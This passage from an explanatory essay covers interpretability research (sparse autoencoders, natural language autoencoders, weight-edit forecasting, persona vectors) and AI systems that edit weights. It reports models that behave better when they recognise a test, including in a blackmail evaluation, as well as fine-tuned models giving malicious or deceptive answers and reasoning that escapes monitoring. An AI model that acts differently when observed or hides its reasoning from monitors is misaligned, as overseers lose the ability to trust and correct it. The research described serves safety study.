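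Superposition could explain such neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first and second are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each of those features is only 0.5. The scheme works well if features rarely occur together, and few texts contain both Korean and web requests. Layers with thousands of neurons have room for far more directions that hardly interfere with one another.

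However, a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations. In the simplest, a layer has as many neurons as features, but the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. If two features have the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), for example, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere with each other.

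A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features in either case. It turns the activations *h* into a list *f* of candidate features, and the list into a reconstruction *ĥ*:

*f* = max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The list *f* is much longer than *h*, but a penalty during training keeps most of its entries at zero. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate each entry most strongly and names it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of that network's confusing neurons into clearer features. They also revealed curve detectors that earlier studies of individual neurons had missed.

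Being able to give a feature a sensible name is only weak evidence that the feature is real. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem with neural networks. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

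### How much the reconstructions leave out

One such test replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and runs the rest of the network from there. If the reconstruction has kept everything important, the network should predict text as well as before. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that even with the best autoencoders of the time, replacing the activations at a single layer usually reduced performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several replacements, which could reduce performance further.

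This was often hard to see from published scores. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, its loss with the layer's activations set to zero is 10, and its loss with the reconstruction is 2.4. The reconstruction recovers 95% of the difference between 10 and 2, but a language model with a loss of 2.4 is much worse than one with a loss of 2. Leo Gao, who built large autoencoders at OpenAI, agreed with Bushnaq that such scores were misleadingly high. Nanda replied that the conversion into compute is hard to make accurately, and that autoencoders might be useful despite their errors. Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

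In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a method called circuit tracing, which shows how features in different layers affect one another on a particular prompt. It uses a replacement network in which features take the place of neurons. For the small model on which the researchers developed the method, the best replacement network chose the same next token as the original about half the time. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even on short, simple prompts, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

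Anthropic was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026 (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*), but several newer tools don't use a list of learned features. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses averaged slopes to convert the activations in a middle layer into a list of words for the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, in *Circuits Updates*) improved it by sorting the activations into groups, calculating slopes for each group separately and mostly ignoring groups that gave poor readings. The new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

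### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words can't express much about how the concepts relate to one another. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, writes whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model they want to study:

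1. They run the model on a text and save the activations of one layer at one token.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the saved activations in place of a token in its prompt. It writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without the original text, and outputs an estimate of the activations.
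4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the estimate more accurate. It also rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers avoided this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of the text and adding a penalty during the main training.

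Accuracy here is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activations and 1 if it is perfect. The first stage of training gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even at 0.7, the typical error is more than half the typical distance between the activations and their average, because the square root of the unexplained 0.3 is about 0.55.

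The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected the model's output. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and adjusted the other words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The second line ended most often in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the change worked only about half the time.

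The tool has also helped researchers find the causes of strange behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

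Many of the descriptions' specific claims are false, though. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was computing.

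The descriptions also leave things out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched them for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test in its own text. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the model's own text mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside the mention did not refer to a test.

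A natural language autoencoder describes activations, so someone has to run the model first. Each description covers one layer at one token. It doesn't show which weights produced the activations, or what those weights would do on another input. Describing a single layer throughout a 1,000-token answer could take almost 500,000 tokens. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that nobody can trace a statement in a description back to the part of the activations that led to it.

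Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a related tool that would describe what happens between an earlier layer and a later one. That would be closer to explaining what the weights do, but each description would still cover only one input, whereas the account of the clock network covers all inputs.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Amodei once compared the goal of interpretability to an extremely precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Two of the largest teams have since moved away from that goal. Nanda, who helped explain the clock network, leads one of them, at Google DeepMind. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, says Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

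His team explained its decision in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Detectors built from a few readable features mostly did no better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, although the team had expected them to. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were more useful for making unexpected discoveries, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

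DeepMind's team was also impressed by how much researchers could do with partial understanding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. Its researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a complete account of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. DeepMind's team concluded that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, though it could not rule out success with more time and investment.

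One commenter objected that researchers can rarely tell in advance what a scientific breakthrough will be good for, citing Newton and Darwin. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to continue it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects instead that if researchers judge every method by its immediate results, they will keep the methods that improve those results, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

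Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team's main focus used to be fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it harder to monitor by reading its text. The team also has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. Finally, it found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to obtain, while work on tools that translate activations into text was progressing faster.

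Both teams were deciding what their researchers should work on for the next year or two, while models improved quickly. Their decisions are fairly good evidence that scaling up the 2024 tools would not have fully explained a network, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent system could do. Such a system could do many years of human research in a short time and would have a strong interest in the result.

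### The case that networks are already readable

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original InceptionV1 research and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had given up on neurons too early. In Cammarata's view, most neurons have understandable functions, and researchers can study them directly without a sparse autoencoder.

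Part of the evidence comes from an improved version of InceptionV1. Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of the original, which he now attributes to faults in the network's design and to weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

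Cammarata also rejects a well-known example of superposition that he had helped to publish. In the original InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons that detect dogs, and the researchers thought that later neurons recovered it. When he re-examined the network, he found no later neurons that read that combination.

Older figures for language models were very low. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, are far higher. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them poles. About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are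 not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

According to Cammarata, neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs often started with one job and gradually extended it, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had combined two things at random.

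*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a companion post by Goodfire that tests how many neurons matter at once in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Goodfire also reports that automatically written explanations can predict when neurons will activate. Testingthewaters finds the work well thought through, but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

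Other evidence still favours superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found features in the network's early layers that individual neurons did not reveal, whereas Cammarata's explanation mainly concerns faults in the late layers. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum comment, argues that reserving a whole neuron for each rare feature would be inefficient. Its author is more surprised that any neurons match single features than that superposition occurs, but also doubts that a list of features could fully explain a network.

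Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. Even if they are right, Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the remaining 2% to 4% of its poles is between 65,000 and 130,000. A name also leaves out how strongly a neuron responds. The "Titanic" neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A system looking for an edit that lowers its loss by 1% could not safely ignore activations that together account for 2.9%.

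Still, if the figures hold up, a system trying to understand itself could start from the neurons it already has, instead of training an autoencoder that loses part of the computation. The remaining work would be to find out how millions of understandable parts combine.

### Whether a short explanation has to exist

Some skills may have no short explanation, as von Neumann suspected was true of recognising visual likeness. If judging whether a sentence sounds natural takes a billion parameters, and no smaller program makes the same judgements, then rewriting the network as ordinary code would produce a program with a billion unlabelled numbers, which would be as hard to understand as the weights. A diagram or a newly invented language would have the same problem, because changing the notation can shorten a description by at most the length of a translator between the two notations, which is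 fixed.

Most data cannot be compressed much. There are 2^*N* different files of *N* bits, but fewer than 2^(*N* − 10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in a thousand can have such a description. But this applies to files chosen at random, and trained networks are not random. For example, the clock network's 200,000 weights carry out a method that can be described in four steps.

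The argument therefore depends on whether a particular skill needs so many parameters, which is very hard to establish. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every task, so a system that searched for a short explanation and failed usually could not prove that none existed.

A long explanation can be easy to use. If a model stores the birthdays of a million people, spread evenly over a century, each date takes about 15 bits. A complete account of them cannot be much shorter than 15 million bits, but a table of names and dates is easy to read. The skills that are hard to explain are those whose parameters cannot be sorted into entries that each have their own meaning.

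Even for those skills, an explanation only has to answer the questions people ask. For example, a network might have a million small weights, one for each cue, and score how natural a sentence sounds by adding the weights of the cues it finds. There may be no shorter way to get every score exactly right. But no score can exceed the sum of the positive weights, and the average score is the sum of each weight multiplied by how often its cue occurs. Both answers cover every sentence without requiring anyone to know why any cue has its weight.

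In a deep network, the cues interact from layer to layer, so simple sums like these no longer work. Some questions are also as complicated as the skill itself, such as whether an edited network would judge every sentence exactly as before. The question of whether it would agree with the original on 99% of ordinary sentences may have a much shorter answer.

An important question for a system that wants to change itself is whether an edit would leave its goals intact. The explanation needed to answer this could be short if the goals depend on a few features, but it might have to cover most of the network if they depend on most of what the network has learned about people and the consequences of actions.

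## Forecasting the effect of a weight edit before making it

A system doesn't have to explain its whole network to forecast the effect of one edit. It can take the slopes of any chosen output from a backward pass, multiply each by the planned change in its weight, and add up the results. This gives the first-order estimate:

change in output ≈ *g · δ*

Here *g* is the gradient and *δ* is the edit. The calculation uses only the present network, so it can be done before the edit is made. It assumes that the output changes linearly with the edit, which is often false for larger edits.

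### A forecast for one neuron

Take a neuron that computes *h* = max(0, *wx* − 1), with *w* = 1 and *x* = 2, so that *h* = 1. While the neuron is on, the slope of *h* with respect to *w* is *x*, which is 2. If we use this slope to predict the effect of lowering *w* by 0.2, we get a drop of 0.4 in *h*, to 0.6, which is correct. If we use it for a reduction of 0.8, we get a drop of 1.6, to −0.6, but the actual value of *h* is 0 because the neuron switches off once *w* falls to 0.5.

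The estimate also misses neurons that switch on. At *x* = 0.5 the slope is zero, yet raising *w* by 2 brings *h* to 0.5. The switching point can be calculated from the formula, but not from the slope alone. In a deep network, an edit also changes the inputs to every later neuron, so working out which ones will switch takes nearly as much computation as running the edited network.

The second-order term, ½ *δ · Hδ*, doesn't help when an edit switches the neuron on or off, because the neuron's response consists of two straight pieces and the second derivative is zero on both. The term does help when weights multiply each other. Suppose an output *y* equals *vh*, with *v* = 3 and *h* = 1, so that *y* = 3. Raising *v* by 1 should add 1, and lowering *w* by 0.2 should subtract 1.2, so the first-order forecast is 2.8. The second-order term adds the product of *x* = 2 and the two changes, 2 × 1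 × (−0.2) = −0.4. This corrects the forecast to 2.4, which matches the actual output, 4 × 0.6.

Suppose another output, *z* = 4 − *h*, depends on the same neuron, and someone wants to reduce *y* from 3 to 1.8. Lowering *w* by 0.2 does this but also raises *z* from 3 to 3.4. Lowering *v* to 1.8 reduces *y* by the same amount without changing *z*. They can correctly forecast the rise in *z* from its gradient, but only if they think to calculate it.

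The two edits also have different effects on other inputs. At *x* = 3, *y* starts at 6. Lowering *w* reduces it to 4.2, while lowering *v* reduces it to 3.6. A test that measured only *y* at *x* = 2 would show no difference between them.

A language model has far more outputs like *z*, especially if superposition makes its features share neurons. An edit might disturb too many things for anyone to list, let alone check on every input.

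### Later layers that compensate for damage

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a further complication. When researchers disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled smaller parts called attention heads, one at a time, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with how much the score changed. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Sometimes a model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a routine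 rescaling of the activations that researchers often ignore. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair followed any simple rule.

A gradient taken through the whole network includes the later layers' response to a small change. Removing an attention head is a larger change, so the later layers could respond quite differently.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did find a simple rule in a narrower setting. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). The contribution of a later part of the network, such as another neuron, was roughly

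*E*(λ) = *c* + γλ

with *c* and γ fixed for that part. If γ is negative, the part normally works against the key neurons. Weakening their signal weakens this opposition, which looks like repair although nothing new has switched on.

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two strengths in between, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). Beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off and the linear rule failed.

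Fitting those lines takes experiments, but the weights alone allow a partial prediction. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely a key neuron's output weights match a later part's input weights. The closeness of the match correlated with the size of γ at 0.55 to 0.82 but did not indicate its sign. A system that only read the weights could therefore guess which parts would react most strongly, but not whether they would reduce the damage or add to it.

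### Locating a fact and editing it

Most research on targeted edits concerns single facts, such as making a model treat Leonardo DiCaprio as a citizen of Syria. A common method, ROME, treats a table of weights *W* as a memory. The activations for the subject's name form a key *k*, and the layer's output *Wk* is the stored value. To store a new value *v* instead, the simplest version adds

Δ = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

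The edited table gives exactly *v* for the key *k*. The output for any other key changes in proportion to that key's overlap with *k*. For a key of the same length whose overlap is a tenth, the output changes by a tenth as much, and for a key at right angles to *k*, it doesn't change. The forecast is therefore exact within one layer. The uncertainty comes from which keys other inputs produce and how later layers transform the result.

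Researchers have used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They garble the subject's name in a prompt, restore the original activations at a few layers, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Layers where much of it returns seem to hold the fact, so they should be the best place to edit.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, predicts where an edit will succeed. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. At the layer where the editing method ROME normally edits that model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This is partly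 because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But those high scores also mean that an edit can override a fact at a layer where tracing finds little sign of it.

Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found tracing a useful guide in models that process speech. Tracing seems to work for some networks, but identifying them requires trial edits.

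Gradients have been somewhat better than tracing for choosing which layer to edit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) multiply the gradients for a fact's old and new answers entry by entry at each layer, then sum the products over a sample of facts. They edit the layer with the highest total. On GPT-2 XL, this gave better overall results than tracing for nearly every combination of editing method and dataset, though the average gain was only about 2%. The method took a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the time needed to try every layer. The best layer also depended mostly on the model, not on the fact, so a system might need to find it only once.

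A map of circuits may need updating more often, so a system planning a long series of edits would have to update it along the way. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning two language models (training them further) on a small set of examples. The attention parts of the circuits moved considerably, even for tasks the models already did well, while the feedforward layers changed less.

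### Side effects of editing facts

If an edit makes a model say that Leonardo DiCaprio is Syrian, the model should also change its answer about which language he speaks to stay consistent. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) predicted whether such changes would follow by comparing the gradients of the two facts. When the gradients point in similar directions, an edit to one fact should also change the other. Gradient similarity had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the success of these intended changes.

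The gradients also predicted some mistakes. After the edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. But for facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change. This is a serious limitation for a system trying to improve one ability without disturbing the others.

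An edit can instead be designed to have no effect on a chosen list of facts. The AlphaEdit method permits only weight changes Δ with Δ*k* = 0 for every key *k* in a sample of facts to preserve, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same no matter how large the change is.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested how far this protection extends. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, over 99% of the edits had worked, but the score for preserving neighbouring facts had fallen from 89.5 to 69.0. Performance held steady through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's proof covers only the sampled keys, and an edit in an earlier layer can change the keys that reach a later one.

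Other methods break down much sooner. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two older methods for editing longer passages reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits, while the new method kept accuracy near the original level through 500. *FisherEdit* (2026) penalises changes to weights that the model's predictions depend on heavily. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000.

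*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) shows that good scores on standard tests can hide other damage. After 1,000 edits with cautious settings, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.75% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the same as before. But its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% on questions about unedited facts, which it answered using retrieved documents that included outdated and misleading ones. On a related measure of misplaced confidence, random weight changes of the same size did about a twentieth as much harm as the edits did.

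Anand also analyzed the edits made by another method, MEMIT, which changes five layers. Together, the changes reduced the spread of the model's preferences between its memory and a document by 38%. When each layer was changed separately, the reductions added up to only about 3%. A forecast based on that sum would have missed more than nine tenths of the damage.

Three of Anand's five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, although all the edited facts had changed as intended. Success on the target is therefore almost no evidence about the state of the rest of the network.

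Networks designed for readability may be easier to edit. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studied a model in which some neurons are nearly always either fully on or fully off. Edits to these neurons had about 370 times fewer side effects, at the median, than edits to neurons with many intermediate values. The rank correlation between how close a neuron is to this on-off behavior and the side effects of editing it was −0.56, so the measure is useful for choosing among many neurons but unreliable for any particular one.

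### Training as an edit

Training also edits the weights, but an optimiser chooses the changes. One step on a training example *a* changes the weights by −η*g*ₐ, where *g*ₐ is the gradient of the loss on that example. Putting this edit into the first-order estimate gives the effect on the loss for any other example *b*:

change in loss on *b* ≈ −η *g*ₐ · *g*_b

Training on *a* improves performance on *b* if the two gradients point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions. But fine-tuning may take thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way.

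People can badly misjudge how fine-tuning will change a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. The researchers had not expected this, and named it emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the change did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on both the code and the context in which the model learned to write it.

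Researchers can now say more about when to expect emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it tended to be more severe in larger models (correlation 0.67). The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, which makes any forecast for a new dataset less certain.

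In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. The activations each question produced before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. But fitting the prediction required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the model had to be trained and tested first.

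### Forecasting changes of character

Persona vectors allow a forecast before training starts. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. They had a model answer questions with a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and then without it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases.

"Persona Vectors" assessed a training set by comparing its answers with those the model would have given to the same prompts, and measuring how far the activations differed along the persona vector for a trait. A large difference means that training will probably push the model towards the trait. This measure correlated strongly with how much the model showed the trait after fine-tuning. The shift along the vector, measured after training, correlated with the trait at 0.76 to 0.97. Many of the training sets were designed to display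 a trait at graded strengths, which makes high correlations easier to reach than with ordinary data.

The directions that represent a model's character traits seem to persist through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from an early stage of a model's training still changed the behaviour of the finished model. A self-modifying system might therefore be able to keep measuring its character with the same vectors after many edits, even if its circuits changed.

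A persona vector describes activations, but a similar method works directly on weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, describes contrastive weight steering. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite. If the resulting weights are *θ*₊ and *θ*₋, the edited model is

*θ′* = *θ* + *k*(*θ*₊ − *θ*₋)

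where *k* sets the strength and can be negative. In their tests, this often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than adding a direction to the activations. On sycophancy, for example, it changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. The forum post *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* suggests why such simple arithmetic works: fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly. The researchers checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

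The same directions can help assess an edit someone else has made. The researchers built an "evil" direction and measured how closely the weight changes from various fine-tuning runs matched it. With a few exceptions, changes that caused emergent misalignment matched more closely than those from control runs. The comparison doesn't require running the fine-tuned model, so a system could use it to reject a suspicious edit before trying it. But the comparison produces only a single number for a trait that people already know how to demonstrate. It would miss misalignment that arises from the model's reasoning during a task, and perhaps any kind too subtle for people to recognise.

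Data attribution estimates how particular training examples affect a model, so it can also be used to forecast the effect of changing the training data. Earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with what happened when researchers removed the examples and retrained. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom made much more accurate predictions by calculating the gradient through the entire training run instead of only at the final weights. Their method predicts the effect of changing the data in a run that has already taken place, which is easier than forecasting a new one. *Follow the Gradient* compares the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of the harmful answers that the misaligned models gave. This could help explain emergent misalignment, but it can only be done after the models have given those answers.

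### Which forecasts work

Researchers rarely write down what they expect an edit to do before they make it, but Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) did so in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*. A climate emulator is a neural network that predicts the weather one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Language-model agents working under human supervision measured how weakening various groups of weights changed a six-hour forecast. From this map of effects, the team made 41 predictions about year-long runs in which they strengthened or weakened six groups by 10%, and 12 of the predictions came true. The map was often right about which quantities would change most on the first day and in which direction, but mostly wrong about where the changes would occur.

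The same team repaired another emulator, NeuralGCM, whose simulated winds became unstable after about four months. Halving six columns of weights kept the winds stable for a year, but zeroing those columns pushed wind speeds past the limit of 150 metres per second. A first-order estimate would have given zeroing twice the effect of halving. The effects of these edits are unusually hard to forecast because weather is chaotic, but an AI agent working on a long task also feeds its outputs back into itself, as the emulator does.

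| What the forecast concerns | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts react most to a weakened signal | Weights only | Correlation 0.55 to 0.82 (Ahmad and colleagues) |
| How the reaction grows with the change | Three trials on the same part | *R*² 0.65 to 0.91 (Ahmad and colleagues) |
| Whether related facts follow an edited one | Gradients | Correlation up to 0.85 (Qin and colleagues) |
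| Whether other facts stay unchanged | Gradients | No significant correlation (Qin and colleagues) |
| Which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly | Earlier activations, and later scores on other questions | 20% to 50% of the variation (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Effects on a simulated climate over a year | Map of six-hour effects | 12 of 41 predictions (Pantiukhin and colleagues) |

Forecasts are better when they concern a known target, such as a related fact or a named trait. At present, researchers have to make edits and test the results to learn reliably what an edit does to abilities nobody thought to measure, how a thousand edits combine, or how an edited system behaves over a long run.

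Edits must also still be tested to find out whether they improve a model at all. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-weight model diagnose its own failures on maths problems and edit its weights without using gradients. The model could test each edit on practice problems before deciding whether to keep it. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Two of the three edits it submitted made it significantly more accurate on new problems.

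## What AI systems can read and change in weights

An AI system that could tell what a network does by reading its weights would need fewer tests than the model in Fan and colleagues' experiments. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used eight kinds of task to test how far OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra can do this. They define weight-space programming as a model reading, repairing or writing weights by reasoning about them, without a training procedure.

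Astra's access to the networks varied widely between tasks. It saw the raw numbers only for networks of up to 172,000 weights. For larger networks it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and in some tasks it could also run the network on batches of examples. The table follows Honnibal (2026), who sorted the tasks by what Astra could use in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. PPO is a standard method for training networks to play games.

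| Task | Weights | Saw raw numbers | Used Python | Ran the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Yes | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Yes | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Name a text model's language and find its copying parts | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | Yes | No | No, but saw one recorded failure | 0% to 100% |
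| Write game-playing networks | 20,000 | Nothing to read | No | No | Beat PPO after 100 million steps |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | No | Yes | 0 to 50 batches | Beat small PPO networks |
| Pick out a sycophantic model | 270 million | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, seeing attention patterns | 270 million | No | Yes | Up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | No | Yes | 50 batches | 7.9% to 48.1% |
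| Improve Gemma 3 at maths | 270 million | No | Yes | 50 batches | Failed |

Every task with a language model involved Python. Honnibal complains that the researchers' summary doesn't separate these tasks from the ones Astra did by looking at weights directly. The summary begins with what Astra can tell "just by looking at the raw weights" and moves on to the Qwen result, so a reader could easily think that Astra repaired a language model by looking at its numbers.

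### Reading what a network is for

In the first task, four networks had each learned a simplified video game on a 10-by-10 grid. Given 17,253 numbers and no tools, Astra named Breakout with 99% confidence. It also recognised Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

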